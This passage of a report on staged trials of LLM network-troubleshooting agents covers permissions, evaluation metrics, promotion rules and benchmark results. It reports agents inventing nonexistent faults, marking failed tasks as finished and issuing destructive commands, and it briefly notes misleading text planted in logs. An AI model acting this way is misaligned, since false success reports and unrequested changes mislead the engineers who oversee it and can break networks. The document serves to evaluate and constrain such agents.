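| Control | Setting on the 100 trial switches |
|---|---|
| Action registry | Contains an action that turns on one named port |
| Allow list | That action only |
| Block list | Turning ports off; resetting routing sessions |
| Protected targets | Management and loopback interfaces; every port that links two switches |
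| Risk ceiling | Medium |
| Remediation | On |
| Dry run | Off |

The ceiling has to be medium because port changes are classed as medium risk. Resetting a routing session is also medium risk, so the allow list is needed to restrict the agent to port fixes.

The registry entry has to be narrow too. The draft's example is an action that toggles an interface on or off, which could turn off a working port. The company cannot fix this with its allow list, because the list only selects from actions that the developers have written. It would have to ask the vendor for an action that can only turn ports on.

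NACM should reinforce these settings in case the agent's software fails. If the switches restore a port through its on/off setting, the company can give the agent's account permission to update only that setting. NACM checks which setting a request would change but not the new value, so the same permission also lets the account turn ports off. The tool therefore has to limit the agent to turning ports on.

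The company must also decide how to exclude the ports that link switches. It could deny access to those ports in the first rules and permit all others in the next. This needs few rules, but if an engineer later uses a former desk port to link two switches, the agent could still change it. Permitting each desk port individually takes more rules but denies the agent access to new links by default.

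If 19 of the agent's 20 weekly proposals are port fixes, it can now make most of them without approval. The routing edit and any fix on a port that links two switches still need an engineer's approval. Under Smith and Pai's rules, the agent could not apply the routing edit even after approval, so an engineer would have to do it.

### What read-only access does not prevent

A switch's configuration can contain passwords and reveal the network's structure. Zeng and colleagues offer the full running configuration, crash files and up to 10,000 lines of logs as read-only resources. They require secrets to be removed from logs and records of MCP messages, but they do not explicitly require this for the configuration text sent to the model. If an outside provider runs the model, that text leaves the company.

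Smith and Pai advise sending the model only what it needs for the diagnosis, without credentials, full topology databases or customer data. They also require a complete log of every prompt and response, and recommend keeping remediation records for at least a year. A password that reached a prompt could therefore remain in those records long after the fault was fixed, so the company should remove secrets before the software builds the prompt.

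NACM can hide sensitive settings. The designers of a device's data model can mark a setting so that ordinary users cannot read it without an explicit rule. A rule that lets the agent read everything would count as explicit permission, so the agent could read the marked settings too. It is safer to rely on the default read access and add rules that deny the agent any secrets the designers did not mark.

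When a switch hides settings from the agent's account, it leaves them out of its reply without giving an error, so the agent may report that a setting is missing when it is only hidden. Engineers need to know which settings the account cannot read before they act on such a report.

Queries also use a device's processor and memory. An agent that sends five queries a minute to each of 100 switches makes 720,000 a day. Yang and colleagues warn that running an MCP server on a network device could itself disrupt the device's normal work. Bilal and colleagues limit the load by giving each tool call τ_i a cost c and setting a budget for the whole task:

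Σ c(τ_i) ≤ B^tool

The company could assign a high weight to fetching a full routing table and a low weight to reading one port's counters. It should also deny the agent permission to lock a configuration. A user without write access may be able to lock the configuration to keep it stable while reading, but the lock stops engineers from changing it.

The remaining danger is that the agent reads something false. An old ticket might describe a port as serving one desk when it now links two switches, or someone might plant misleading text in a log. Bilal and colleagues sort sources into three levels of trust. Approved policies and signed configuration records are authoritative, tickets and runbooks (written repair procedures) are advisory, and chat logs and log text that users can influence are untrusted. Untrusted material may suggest a hypothesis, but it must not lead to a change without independent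 checks.

In the read-only stage, an engineer reads the agent's report, logs in with full write access and makes the change. NACM will permit that engineer's command even if the report is wrong. Cui and colleagues therefore want the system to record which documents influenced a recommendation, with their versions and dates. For the port in the old ticket, the report should show the ticket's date beside the switch's current list of neighbouring devices, so the engineer can see the conflict before turning the port on.

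## How a trial on part of a network is run, and what its results prove

An agent may give engineers wrong reports even when its permissions are set correctly, so the company needs a trial to find out how often that happens on its own network. The company first chooses the part of the network where it will test the agent. It then asks the agent to diagnose past incidents, followed by live ones, and compares the answers with the causes that engineers found independently.

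### Choosing the trial slice

While the agent can only read, the company would learn more from a trial on a mix of offices, data-centre racks and older equipment than from one on 100 switches in a quiet office. The quiet office would probably be safest, but the agent would see few faults there and perhaps no routing problems. Safety matters more once the agent can write, so the company may then want to move the trial to a part of the network where a failure could not spread.

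The mix should not be too wide either. The analyst firm CIMI Corp suggests dividing a network into zones, such as the data centre, the branches or one vendor's equipment, and applying AI to each zone separately. It argues that the more conditions a system has to deal with, the less likely each one is to turn up during a learning period. The same is true of a test period. If the company spreads its 100 switches evenly over ten zones, it gets evidence from only ten switches in each.

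The slice also has to produce enough faults to count. *LinkSonar* describes a failure-detection system without a language model that found more than 200 failures in six months in a data centre with hundreds of switches. If the data centre had 500 switches, a slice of 100 would produce about three failures every two weeks. The example company's agent sees more faults because it also handles minor port faults, but a company whose network has fewer faults would need a longer trial.

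### Replaying past incidents

In a replay, the agent receives the alarms, logs and counters from an old incident and has to name the cause. In a few days, the company can replay years of incidents from all 2,000 switches, including rare ones that may never occur in the trial slice.

The data has to stop at the moment engineers began investigating. If the agent can read the closed ticket, or a runbook written after the incident, it may find the answer there. The company should also exclude from the score any incidents it used to improve the agent's prompts.

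Old records may be incomplete. *Towards LLM-Based Failure Localization in Production-Scale Networks* by Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) describes BiAn, a diagnosis system at Alibaba Cloud. Engineers there wanted BiAn to use the network's layout and the order of events, but the older logs did not include that information, so they had to wait for enough new incidents. A company planning a trial should start saving such data months beforehand.

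A replay also limits what the agent can investigate. On a live network, it could query a neighbouring switch or check whether the errors are still rising, but in a replay it has only the saved data.

### Shadow mode and the true cause

In shadow mode, the agent works on live data and records what it would do, but nobody carries out its suggestions. For example, when errors shut down a port, the agent might record that a damaged cable caused them and that it would re-enable the port after a repair. The engineers on duty deal with the fault as usual, without seeing the agent's notes.

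Engineers should write down the cause of a fault before they see the agent's answer. Suppose an engineer reads the agent's answer, "damaged cable", fits a new cable and sees the errors stop. She may record a damaged cable as the cause, although the old one was only loose. The agent would then get credit for a wrong answer because that answer influenced her record. An engineer who had not seen it might have tried pushing the old cable back in first.

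Two engineers can judge the difficult cases separately. If they can't agree, the company should report the case as unresolved and keep it in the totals. Faults that are hard for engineers are probably hard for the agent too, so dropping them would make the agent look better than it is.

Alibaba instead used shadowing to measure whether BiAn helps operators. While the on-call operators handled an incident, another operator investigated it with BiAn's help. BiAn cut the time needed to find the cause by 20.5% on average, and by 55.2% in high-risk incidents. Wang and colleagues matched the operators' expertise as well as they could, but differences between the operators may still explain some of the time saved. The test doesn't measure how often BiAn is right, because operators can recover from a wrong suggestion.

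Somebody then has to mark the agent's answers, and software that compares wording marks them badly. In one case from *CloudIR-Bench* (2026), a test of how well language models explain cloud incidents, file uploads failed because of a configuration change to a load balancer, which spreads requests across servers. A model attributed the failures to an unspecified backend service, API or database. It still scored well on two standard measures of word overlap because its answer repeated phrases such as "file upload". Similarly, "errors on port 12 due to a damaged cable" and "errors on port 12 due to a faulty switch" share most of their words but call for different repairs.

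Language models can compare meaning instead. *Benchmarking LLM-Driven Network Configuration Repair* (2026) uses three of them in place of experts to grade diagnoses against a list of the real faults. If the company does this, its engineers should check a sample of the grades.

Asking engineers for their opinion is easier still. In a case study by Nakamura and Eguchi (2026), *How Helpful is LLM Assistance in Network Operations?*, over 100 network engineers assessed a language model's help in building and running a large demonstration network. But engineers may find a tool helpful even when its answer is wrong. Alibaba's operators rarely rated BiAn's explanations as unhelpful, and Wang and colleagues say the explanations often gave useful context even when BiAn had ranked the wrong device first.

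### What to measure

The company needs several figures, because an agent can do well on one and badly on another.

| Measure | How to calculate it |
|---|---|
| Top-k accuracy | Share of real faults for which the agent's first k answers include the true cause |
| False alarm rate | Share of healthy cases in which the agent reports a fault |
| Missed fault rate | Share of real faults for which the agent reports that nothing is wrong |
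| Calibration | Difference between the agent's stated confidence and the share of its answers that are right |
| Correct refusal rate | Share of cases with too little evidence in which the agent declines to name a cause |

Top-k accuracy suits a tool that gives engineers a ranked list, since an engineer with time to check three devices benefits even if the faulty one comes third. An agent in the bounded-autonomy stage acts on its first answer, so only top-1 accuracy is relevant. Top-k accuracy also depends on how many candidates are ranked. BiAn ranks six devices, so a random order would put the faulty one in the top three half the time. *When LLMs Listen to Experts* reports that OScope, another system at Alibaba, had the right cause in its top five for 90% of operating-system failures, which is hard to compare with a top-three score for network devices.

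Top-k accuracy also leaves out healthy networks. According to *FaulT-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for network troubleshooting agents, the developers of systems at ByteDance, Meta and Alibaba tested them only on incidents with a real fault and an accurate report. They did not measure how often a system reported a fault that did not exist, or accepted a user's report that blamed the wrong device. The company should therefore include tickets filed when the network was healthy, and some that blame the wrong switch.

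Suppose 40 of 100 tickets involve a network fault and the other 60 come from problems with laptops or applications. An agent that misses 5% of the faults and raises a false alarm on 20% of the other tickets would report 50 faults. Engineers would waste time on the 12 false alarms, nearly a quarter of the reports.

When several devices are at fault together, the company can measure the agent's precision, which is the share of the devices it named that are faulty, and its recall, which is the share of the faulty devices that it named.

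Calibration matters because engineers may check a confident answer less carefully. *RAudit* (2026), which proposes a method of auditing models' reasoning, defines a calibrated model as one that is right 80% of the time when it claims to be 80% confident. It may fail by being confident in wrong answers or doubtful about right ones. To test for both, the company can group the answers into bands. If band b contains n_b of the n answers, with average confidence c_b and accuracy a_b, then

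calibration error = Σ (n_b / n) × |a_b − c_b|

For example, suppose an agent gives 50 answers at 90% confidence and gets 40 right, then gives 50 at 60% confidence and gets 35 right. Its calibration error is 0.10, because it was overconfident by ten percentage points in the first group and underconfident by ten in the second. Comparing only its average confidence with its overall accuracy would miss this error, since both are 75%.

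A model's own confidence figure may be of little use. *ARGUS* (2026) describes a prototype tool that diagnoses faults in Kubernetes, a system for running software across many servers. The developers found that the confidence figure was uncalibrated and inconsistent between runs of the same incident. They replaced it with a label based on how many tool calls succeeded and how many other sources contributed, such as runbooks and similar incidents. The label is consistent, but it reflects how much evidence the tool gathered, so the company would still need to check whether answers with higher labels are right more often.

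BiAn's scores have a similar weakness. When Wang and colleagues asked the model for an explanation, it gave the leading device a higher score, for instance 0.7 instead of 0.5, but its accuracy did not improve. The scores are still useful for finding hard cases. If the first round produces a clear leader, BiAn stops there, which cuts processing time by 30% and lowers accuracy by only half a percentage point.

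To test whether the agent declines to name a cause when it lacks evidence, the company can withhold the log entry that identified the cause. It also has to count how often the agent declines when the evidence is sufficient, because otherwise an agent that always declined would get a perfect score. BiAn's scores have to add up to 1 across the suspects, so they cannot show that none of the suspects is at fault.

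For all these measures, the company should score whole cases rather than single steps. In TechTarget's *Why AI in network operations requires human judgment* (2026), Jason Lovelace, who leads a product management team at IBM, warns that an invented fact at step four or five can make steps 17 to 19 unreliable. Even if each step were 99% reliable and errors were independent, an agent would complete 19 steps without a mistake only 83% of the time.

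### BiAn's results at Alibaba Cloud

In a typical week, automatic rules repair 2,377 anomalies in Alibaba Cloud's network, and operators investigate 202 incidents that the rules can't handle. BiAn uses language models to help with those investigations. The monitoring system first picks six suspect devices. Language models then summarise each device's alerts from 11 monitoring tools and check for seven kinds of problem, such as congestion or a link that keeps going up and down. Another model scores how likely each device is to be the source of the incident.

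If no device stands out, BiAn drops the least suspicious ones and adds a network map and a timeline. It repeats this step three times and averages the rankings, because a model's answers vary between runs. Operators read the ranked list and decide what to do, so BiAn works like an agent in the read-only stage.

Wang and colleagues tested BiAn on 357 real incidents from a 17-month period and compared it with an existing tool that selects the device with the most alerts as the cause.

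| Faulty device ranked | BiAn | Device with most alerts |
|---|---|---|
| First | 95.5% | 86.3% |
| In the top two | 98.6% | 88.9% |
| In the top three | 99.3% | 93.0% |

BiAn's advantage in first-place accuracy is about nine percentage points. With 357 cases, chance alone could shift its 95.5% accuracy by about two points either way.

BiAn's average accuracy of 95.5% comes mostly from easy incidents. Its accuracy was 95.7% on incidents whose cause had taken up to a minute to find, 92.9% on those that had taken one to five minutes, and lower on longer ones. For these results to average 95.5%, roughly nine in ten test cases must have been in the up-to-a-minute group. In high-risk incidents, where many alarms arrive at once, accuracy fell below 90%.

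The choice of cases could also have affected the result. At 202 incidents a week, operators would have handled about 15,000 in 17 months, so the test used about 2% of them. Wang and colleagues selected non-trivial incidents, which probably made the test harder, but required good data, which probably made it easier. The initial list of six suspects omits the faulty device 1% to 2% of the time. BiAn does not yet handle faults in the links between devices, and it can struggle when several devices fail together. It also cannot detect traffic loss that triggers no alert.

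BiAn's answers may not have been marked blind. Operators confirmed the faulty device at post-incident reviews and also rated BiAn's explanations at such reviews, so they may have known its answer when they decided on their own.

Wang and colleagues also ran BiAn with four other models, and its top-1 accuracy ranged from 93.2% to 95.7%. All five models date from 2024, and newer ones may do better. The results are a good reason to give operators a tool like BiAn, but a weaker reason to let it isolate devices by itself, because it was less accurate in the incidents where a mistake could do the most harm. Wang and colleagues consider a fix to the wrong device tolerable in most cases, but a smaller company with fewer spare paths might not.

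### What a clean record proves

In the propose stage, the company can start counting wrong changes. Suppose engineers find nothing wrong with the agent's first n proposals. The standard formula for a confidence limit breaks down when there are no failures, according to Winkler, Smith and Fryback, in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems*, but a simple rule can replace it. If each proposal has a chance p of being wrong, and the proposals are independent, the chance that all n are right is (1 − p)^n. The upper limit is the value of p that makes this chance 5%:

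(1 − p)^n = 0.05

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. Winkler and colleagues call the approximation very accurate for large n. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommend it for n above 30. They were writing for surgeons, some of whom reported series of operations without a death or complication.

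| Clean proposals | Upper limit on the error rate | Time at 20 proposals a week |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | 5 weeks |
| 300 | 1% | 15 weeks |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 150 weeks, or nearly three years |

A run of 300 proposals without an error supports the claim that the error rate is below 1%, because a true rate of 1% or more would produce such a run less than 5% of the time. Lovelace told network engineers that 80% accuracy is not enough and that they should aim to maintain or improve on "three nines", or 99.9%. He was talking about network availability, but a company that wanted 99.9% of its agent's changes to be right would need a trial of nearly three years, as the last row shows.

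These times are for all proposals together, and they differ by action class. Port fixes make up 19 of the 20 weekly proposals, so 300 of them take about 16 weeks. Routing edits, at one a week, would take nearly six years to reach 300. With the harms and savings assumed earlier, unsupervised routing edits need an error rate below 0.4%. Showing that would take 750 clean edits, or more than 14 years.

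A wrong proposal raises the upper limit, but the record is still useful. With one error, the limit is about 4.7/n, and with two it is about 6.3/n. The four errors in 200 proposals from the earlier example give an estimated error rate of 2%, with an upper limit of about 4.6%.

Requiring a perfect record can also reject an acceptable agent. An agent with a true error rate of 0.5% is well inside a 1% limit, but it has only a 22% chance of getting through 300 proposals without an error. If the company keeps starting new trials until one succeeds, it may instead accept an agent whose error rate is not below the limit. An agent with an error rate of 1% has a 5% chance of passing each trial, so if the company tried ten such agents, the chance that at least one passed would be about 40%.

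The upper limit is already cautious, so if the company multiplies the limit for wrong proposals by a similar limit for gates that fail, the result is more pessimistic than 95% confidence requires. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* warns that this can distort comparisons between options.

### When the 3/n rule fails

The rule assumes independent cases. If a faulty batch of cables shuts down ten ports in one afternoon, the agent may make the same diagnosis ten times, and the company has learned little more than it would from one port. For groups of m cases whose results have a correlation r, statisticians estimate the effective number as

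n_eff = n / (1 + (m − 1)r)

If the 300 port fixes came in groups of ten and results within each group had a correlation of 0.5, they would count as about 55 independent cases, and the upper limit would be 5.5% instead of 1%. If the results within each group were identical, there would be only 30 independent cases and the limit would be 10%. Alibaba's monitoring system merges related reports into one incident, and the company should do the same before it counts cases. Ten runs of the agent on one incident also shouldn't be counted as ten independent cases.

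The rule also depends on the agent and the network staying the same. In the comparison of models for BiAn, the weakest model made over 50% more errors than the strongest with the same prompts, although some of that gap may be chance. If a provider replaces the model behind the company's agent, the old record describes a different system. New switch software, a redesigned network or a new prompt can have the same effect. Alibaba's engineers update BiAn's prompts every few months.

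Counting for longer on the same slice can't easily solve the problem of rare faults. A fault that occurs twice a year across 2,000 switches would appear on a slice of 100 about once in ten years, so the chance of seeing it during a 15-week trial is about 3%. If the company had 50 kinds of fault this rare, each with its own cause, it would see about 100 rare faults a year across the network but only five on the slice, and rarely two of the same kind.

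Replays help here because they can use incidents from the whole network. Five years of records would contain about ten examples of a fault that occurs twice a year. The company can also create faults in a laboratory. It can also run the agent in shadow mode on all 2,000 switches while letting it write to only 100, which would produce 400 proposals a week. Cases from the same week might share the same software, weather or maintenance work, so the company should still collect them over several weeks.

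### How earlier successes lowered the risk rating at Rogers

The Rogers outage of July 2022 shows the danger of giving past success too much weight. Xona Partners found that Rogers had rated the first change in its core network upgrade as high risk and later ones as medium. Rogers rated the filter deletion in the sixth phase as low risk because it used an algorithm "that weighs prior success into the risk assessment value".

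Five successful phases were very little evidence. Even if all five had involved the same kind of work, they would only have supported a failure rate below 45%. (This figure comes from the exact formula, because the 3/n approximation, which gives 60%, is too rough for so few phases.) The deletion was a different kind of change from the earlier work, so even that limit did not apply to it.

Xona Partners say that industry practice calls for a laboratory test before a change of this kind, but the low rating allowed Rogers to skip it. After the crash, the engineers suspected both the deletion and another change in the same upgrade that they had marked as completed without issues.

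Rogers has since replaced the algorithm. Xona Partners conclude that the new one would have classed the deletion as a restricted type of change, which needs stricter audits and approval, and so rated it high risk. They add that the new algorithm is complex and that only use will show how well it works. The CRTC wrote in its *Secretary General Letter addressed to Jason Ball* (2024) that Rogers' measures had addressed the cause of the outage.

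### A written rule for promotion and demotion

An agent's record with one class of action should therefore count only towards that class. *From Network Automation to Trustworthy Autonomous Networking in the LLM Era* (Zhang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) makes the related argument that a system's degree of automation is an unreliable guide to whether it can safely change a network, and that its authority should match what it can infer and verify.

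The company should write its rule before the trial starts, so that nobody can adjust the standard to fit the results. For ports that serve a single desk, the rule might be:

| Event | Consequence for port fixes |
|---|---|
| The agent ranks the true cause first in at least 90 of 100 port faults, marked blind, and raises at most 5 false alarms in 100 healthy cases | It may propose fixes |
| It makes 100 clean proposals | It may apply fixes that a person has approved |
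| It reaches 300 clean fixes in total, and has applied at least 100 of them itself | It may apply fixes without approval |
| One fix is wrong before the agent reaches 300 | It needs 475 fixes in total with no further error; after a second error, 630 |
| Two fixes are wrong within any 100 | It goes back one stage |
| A fix affects anything beyond the named port | It goes back to read-only, and its count returns to zero |
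| The model, prompt, tools or switch software changes, or the company widens the action class | It goes back to proposing fixes, and its count returns to zero |

A proposal counts as wrong if it names the wrong port, breaks a policy or needs correction, even if an engineer or a gate stops it. Bilal and colleagues include human intervention among the things a company should measure, and this definition ensures that errors corrected by engineers are still counted. For one fault in five, an engineer can write a fix before seeing the agent's proposal, so that the proposal doesn't influence the answer it is marked against.

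The agent needs only 100 clean proposals for the approved-write stage because a person still checks every fix. The 1% limit for acting alone is much stricter than the 50% that the earlier decision rule allows for port fixes. But if one bad fix in 200 could cause an outage as large as the one at Rogers, the tolerable error rate would fall to about 1.7%, so the 1% limit leaves some margin. The limit also costs about $58,000 in lost savings, based on the earlier figures, because of the 16-week wait on the trial slice.

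Extending the count after an error, rather than restarting it, keeps the error in the evidence. But it also gives a poor agent more chances to pass. An agent with a true error rate of 1% would pass about 9% of the time under this rule, compared with 5% if the company allowed no errors.

The demotion rule has to remove an agent that makes too many errors, but rarely demote a reliable one that happens to make two close together. If an agent's error rate rose to 5%, it would have a 96% chance of making at least two errors in its next 100 fixes, and so of losing its authority within about five weeks. At an error rate of 0.5%, the chance of demotion over 100 fixes would be 9%.

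With only one routing edit a week, the company can't collect enough evidence from the trial slice, and it should not use the results of port fixes to judge routing edits. It can let the agent propose routing edits indefinitely without letting it apply them.

Frequent updates could also keep port fixes from ever reaching the last stage. If the provider changed the model every three months, the agent would complete only about 250 port fixes between resets. The company could ask the provider to keep one version available for longer. It could also replay its stored incidents with each new model and run the model in shadow mode across all 2,000 switches before it replaces the old one. At about 380 port fixes a week, four weeks of shadow mode would give the new model over 1,500 cases. The company could change its rule to count those cases as proposals, but the new model would still have to apply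 100 approved fixes before it acted alone.

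## Whether accurate diagnosis predicts safe changes

The company's written rule is to judge an agent's fixes separately from its diagnoses, because skill at diagnosis might not carry over to changes. Besides diagnosing the fault, an agent has to know what else depends on a setting before it can safely change it.

Several research teams have tested one skill or the other on emulated networks, where real routing software runs on virtual devices.

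### Diagnosis from unreliable tickets

*FaulT-Bench*, published in August 2026, tests diagnosis in 200 scenarios on eight emulated networks with 4 to 32 devices each. Each scenario begins with a helpdesk ticket that may be wrong.

The researchers tested three agents. Claude Code, a general coding agent, and SADE, which adds troubleshooting playbooks, both ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6. ReAct, a simple loop of reasoning and tool calls, ran on GPT-5. Each agent had the same 22 tools and 20 turns, and attempted every scenario three times. A language model scored the answers, giving up to 0.7 for the right diagnosis and up to 0.3 for the explanation.

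| What the ticket does | Scenarios | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Describes a real fault accurately | 80 | 0.932 |
| Blames the wrong device | 24 | 0.957 |
| Gives the wrong cause | 24 | 0.911 |
| Reports a fault on a healthy network | 72 | 0.820 |

Misleading tickets did little harm when there was a real fault, because a stopped service or a missing route leaves evidence the agent can find. On healthy networks, the agents usually disproved the reported symptom but sometimes kept looking until they found a harmless condition to blame. Claude Code reported a nonexistent fault in 11% of the runs it finished, ReAct in 16% and SADE in 24%. SADE's explanations on these networks still scored highest for reasoning, so a well-argued report can describe a fault that doesn't exist.

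The agents invented faults more often when tickets were vague. When the researchers removed all addresses and device names from a ticket and made its writer sound unsure, the agents invented faults in 47% of finished runs. Unlike a definite claim, a vague complaint gave them nothing to check against the network and disprove.

*FaulT-Bench* also scored the agents' suggested fixes, which averaged 0.946 out of 1 for accurately reported faults. But the judge only read the fixes, and nobody applied them to the network. The researchers also wrote the tickets themselves because real ones are hard to obtain.

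### Changes on emulated routers

In *NetConfArena*, Liu, Xie and colleagues at Tsinghua University (2026) tested whether agents can configure routers (a different Liu led the Google team). They turned manuals and tutorials into 96 task templates and made five versions of each, varying details such as addresses and interface names. The agents worked on emulated networks that ran router vendors' own software. In up to 20 turns, they could read configurations, enter commands, run diagnostic checks and wait for routes to settle. Hidden tests then checked how the network behaved.

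Four models attempted all 480 tasks with their extended reasoning mode on and off, for a total of 3,840 runs.

| Model | Tasks passed, reasoning mode off | Tasks passed, reasoning mode on |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 4.6% | 9.4% |
| Qwen3-32B | 23.3% | 42.1% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 65.6% | 79.4% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 85.2% | 73.8% |

A model passed a task only if it met every test. With reasoning off, DeepSeek V4 Flash met an average of 91% of the tests per task but passed only 66% of the tasks. The lower figure matters more to a network operator, because a route that meets three of its four requirements may still send traffic the wrong way.

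The agents also submitted some tasks as finished when they were not. In its better setting, DeepSeek V4 Pro submitted about 76% of tasks within the limit, and about 4% of those failed. With reasoning off, DeepSeek V4 Flash failed 23% of the tasks it submitted. An engineer who relied on the agent's report of success would miss these errors.

Some evidence suggests that checking the network helps agents change it correctly. The DeepSeek agents, which got better results, spent 52% to 59% of their actions on checking, while Qwen3-8B spent a far larger share of its actions on changes than they did. But the models differ in many other ways, so the checking may not explain the better results. Some failures also had little to do with diagnosis. In one run, an agent replaced the addresses it had been given with its own scheme, producing a coherent configuration that didn't match the task.

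*NetAgentBench* (Twabi, Ding and Kondo, 2026) reports much lower success. Its five tasks, three on configuration and two on troubleshooting, ran on emulated routers with open-source software. Agents had up to 100 turns and 30 minutes. GPT-5 completed 24% of its runs, and the other three models, Llama 3.3 and two versions of Qwen3-Coder, completed 5% to 12%. GPT-5 succeeded in 60% of runs on the basic task but only 13% at the intermediate level and 17% at the expert level.

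GPT-5 also had the highest rate of what Twabi and colleagues call meltdowns, at 38.7% of runs. A run counts as a meltdown if, for example, the agent repeats one command four times in a row or issues three destructive commands within any five. Most of GPT-5's meltdowns were destructive. It also attempted more than Llama 3.3, which gave up after fewer than four turns on average and so had less opportunity to do damage.

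These percentages are rough. The paper describes 25 repetitions of each task, but 75 runs per model across five tasks is 15 repetitions of each, and the published success rates fit 15. Repeating a task also adds less evidence than testing a new one. The gap between GPT-5's 24% and DeepSeek V4 Pro's 85% doesn't show which model is better at configuration, because the two benchmarks used different tasks, tools and limits.

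### A change that removed an earlier one

*NetConfArena* includes the full record of a run in which the agent met all its goals but broke something along the way. Four routers form a ring in which Core links to Aria and Brick, and both of those link to Eason. Three small networks sit behind Core. The routers use RIP, an old routing protocol that picks the path with the fewest hops and treats a distance of 16 hops as unreachable.

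The agent had three goals. Traffic for the first network had to enter Core from Brick's side. Brick had to reach the second network by the longer path through Eason. Eason had to have no route to the third network.

1. For the first goal, the agent configured Core to add 5 to the distance of the first network in the updates it sends to Aria. This made the path through Aria look longer.
2. For the third goal, the agent configured Core to add 16 to the distance of the third network in the same updates. Core accepted the command without a warning. But it could hold only one such rule for that interface and direction, so the new rule replaced the earlier one.
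3. The agent waited 30 seconds and checked the routes. Aria was again sending traffic for the first network straight to Core. Aria also had no route to the third network, while Eason, which was supposed to lose that route, still had one through Brick.
4. The agent read Core's configuration and found that the first rule was missing. It removed the new rule, restored the old one, and moved the block on the third network to Eason.

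After 19 turns, the network passed every hidden test, and the run received full marks because the tests checked only the final state. On a live network, anyone behind Aria would have lost access to the third network until the agent reversed its change.

The agent checked the first network, and so found the missing rule, because that network was one of its goals. If an engineer had instead added the rule a year earlier for a branch office that the task did not mention, the agent might never have checked that office, and the hidden tests would not have covered it. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that a configuration could pass all their tests and still leak routes or break connections outside the task. The same could happen with the example company's weekly routing edit.

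### Correctness and safety as separate scores

Zhou, Ruan and colleagues (2025), in *NETARENA*, deal with part of this problem by checking the network after every step. NetArena, first posted in June 2025, gives a task Q two pass-or-fail scores:

- Correct(Q) = 1 if the final state matches the target
- Safe(Q) = 1 if every state s₁, …, s_T satisfies the constraints C_Q

The constraints may include a minimum bandwidth or a ban on disrupting a working service. If the constraints had required Aria to keep its routes, the RIP run would have scored 1 for correctness and 0 for safety.

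The benchmark generates tasks that involve planning capacity in a data centre, repairing routes in an emulated network, or fixing network policies in Kubernetes. The tested agents were GPT-4o with three styles of prompting and Qwen2.5-72B with two. Average correctness was 24%, and the best agent stayed below 60%. In one routing failure, a model assigned the wrong addresses and broke working connections.

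Some agents reached correct answers through unsafe steps, while others made few unsafe changes but often failed to fix the fault. A company therefore needs to score both correctness and safety, because an agent that does nothing would get a perfect safety score.

Small tests can hide differences in safety. On 150 Kubernetes tasks, a GPT-4o agent and a Qwen agent had similar scores for correctness and safety. On 2,000 tasks, the GPT-4o agent was noticeably less safe than the Qwen agent. For a rate near 50%, the margin of error is about eight percentage points either way with 150 tasks and about two with 2,000.

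Zhou and colleagues also trained small models on capacity planning tasks at different levels of difficulty. A model trained on the second level got every task at that level right but failed at the third, where its safety score was still reasonable. Correctness and safety can therefore vary separately even when the model and the kind of task stay the same.

### Does any study measure both skills?

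None of these four benchmarks gives a model separate scores for its diagnoses and for the changes it applies. *FaulT-Bench* grades fixes only as text, *NetConfArena* tests only configuration, and the other two don't score diagnosis separately. *Benchmarking LLM-Driven Network Configuration Repair* grades both diagnoses and repairs, but its models edit configuration files rather than a running network. No one appears to have measured how well accurate diagnosis correlates with safe changes for agents that change running networks.

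*FaulT-Bench* and NetAgentBench both tested GPT-5 on emulated routers running the same open-source software, which allows a loose comparison. GPT-5 averaged 0.941 for diagnosing accurately reported faults in *FaulT-Bench* but completed only 24% of its runs in NetAgentBench, which suggests that a high diagnosis score does not reliably predict success at configuration. Building a working BGP setup is probably harder than finding one stopped service, so the difference between the two results does not measure the gap between reading and writing. GPT-5's suggested fixes in *FaulT-Bench* scored 0.924, so it may do well at small repairs and badly at larger configuration work.

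The closest direct test, *SREGym* (Clark, Su and colleagues, 2026), comes from cloud software. It gave agents 90 failures in live Kubernetes systems. The agents used Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Kimi K2.5, and each submitted a diagnosis before trying to repair the system. A language model marked the diagnosis against nine yes-or-no questions, with seven needed to pass. A program then checked whether the fault was gone and the system was healthy again. Depending on the agent and model, 38% to 73% of diagnoses and 40% to 79% of repairs succeeded.

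Agents' repairs worked 68% to 89% of the time when the diagnosis was right, compared with 22% to 62% when it was wrong. A correct diagnosis is a useful sign that a repair will work, but even the best agent failed to repair about one in nine of the systems it had diagnosed correctly. Part of the link may exist because some problems are hard both to diagnose and to repair.

If d is the share of correct diagnoses, a is the success rate of repairs that follow them, and b is the success rate after wrong diagnoses, then

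repair rate = d × a + (1 − d) × b

If an agent repairs 80% of the faults it diagnoses correctly (a = 0.8) and 40% of those it misdiagnoses (b = 0.4), both within the ranges that Clark and colleagues found, then at 70% diagnostic accuracy it repairs 68% of all faults. Raising its accuracy to 95% raises the repair rate to only 78%. Even with perfect diagnosis, the agent would fail to repair one fault in five, because a would still be 0.8.

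Research on software bugs suggests that the kind of diagnosis matters. *From Finding to Fixing* (2026) analysed 16,248 attempts by agents to repair code. More accurate methods of locating a bug did not consistently lead to more repairs, although an accurate location saved the agent some searching. Explaining the bug's cause could raise the success rate more than giving its location alone. *Improving Repair Agents with Cause-Chain Diagnoses* (2026) reports a larger effect. The success rate of five agents running on Claude Haiku 4.5 rose from 48.5% to 70.9% when they received a diagnosis that traced the chain of causes.

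Many network tools mainly report where a fault is. BiAn, for example, ranks devices for an engineer to check but doesn't necessarily identify what to change. An agent can also locate a fault without understanding how it spread. *Beyond Fault Localization* (2026) examined 5,000 diagnostic runs on microservices, applications made of many small cooperating programs. Agents that named the right source often described the links between the affected services incompletely. An agent that misses such a link might repair one service and disrupt another that depends on it.

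The example company should therefore score the location, the cause and the affected services separately. A diagnosis could earn one mark for "port 12", another for "damaged cable" and a third for "serves one desk". The third mark is the most relevant to whether a change would be safe.

### The age of the models

| Study | Models tested | Models' release years | Best result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhou and colleagues | GPT-4o, Qwen2.5-72B | 2024 | Below 60% correct |
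| Twabi and colleagues | GPT-5, Llama 3.3, two Qwen3-Coder models | 2024 to 2026 | 24% of runs completed |
| *FaulT-Bench* | Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5 | 2025 and 2026 | Diagnosis score of 0.942 on accurate tickets |
| Liu and colleagues | Two Qwen3 models, two DeepSeek V4 models | 2025 and 2026 | 85% of tasks passed |
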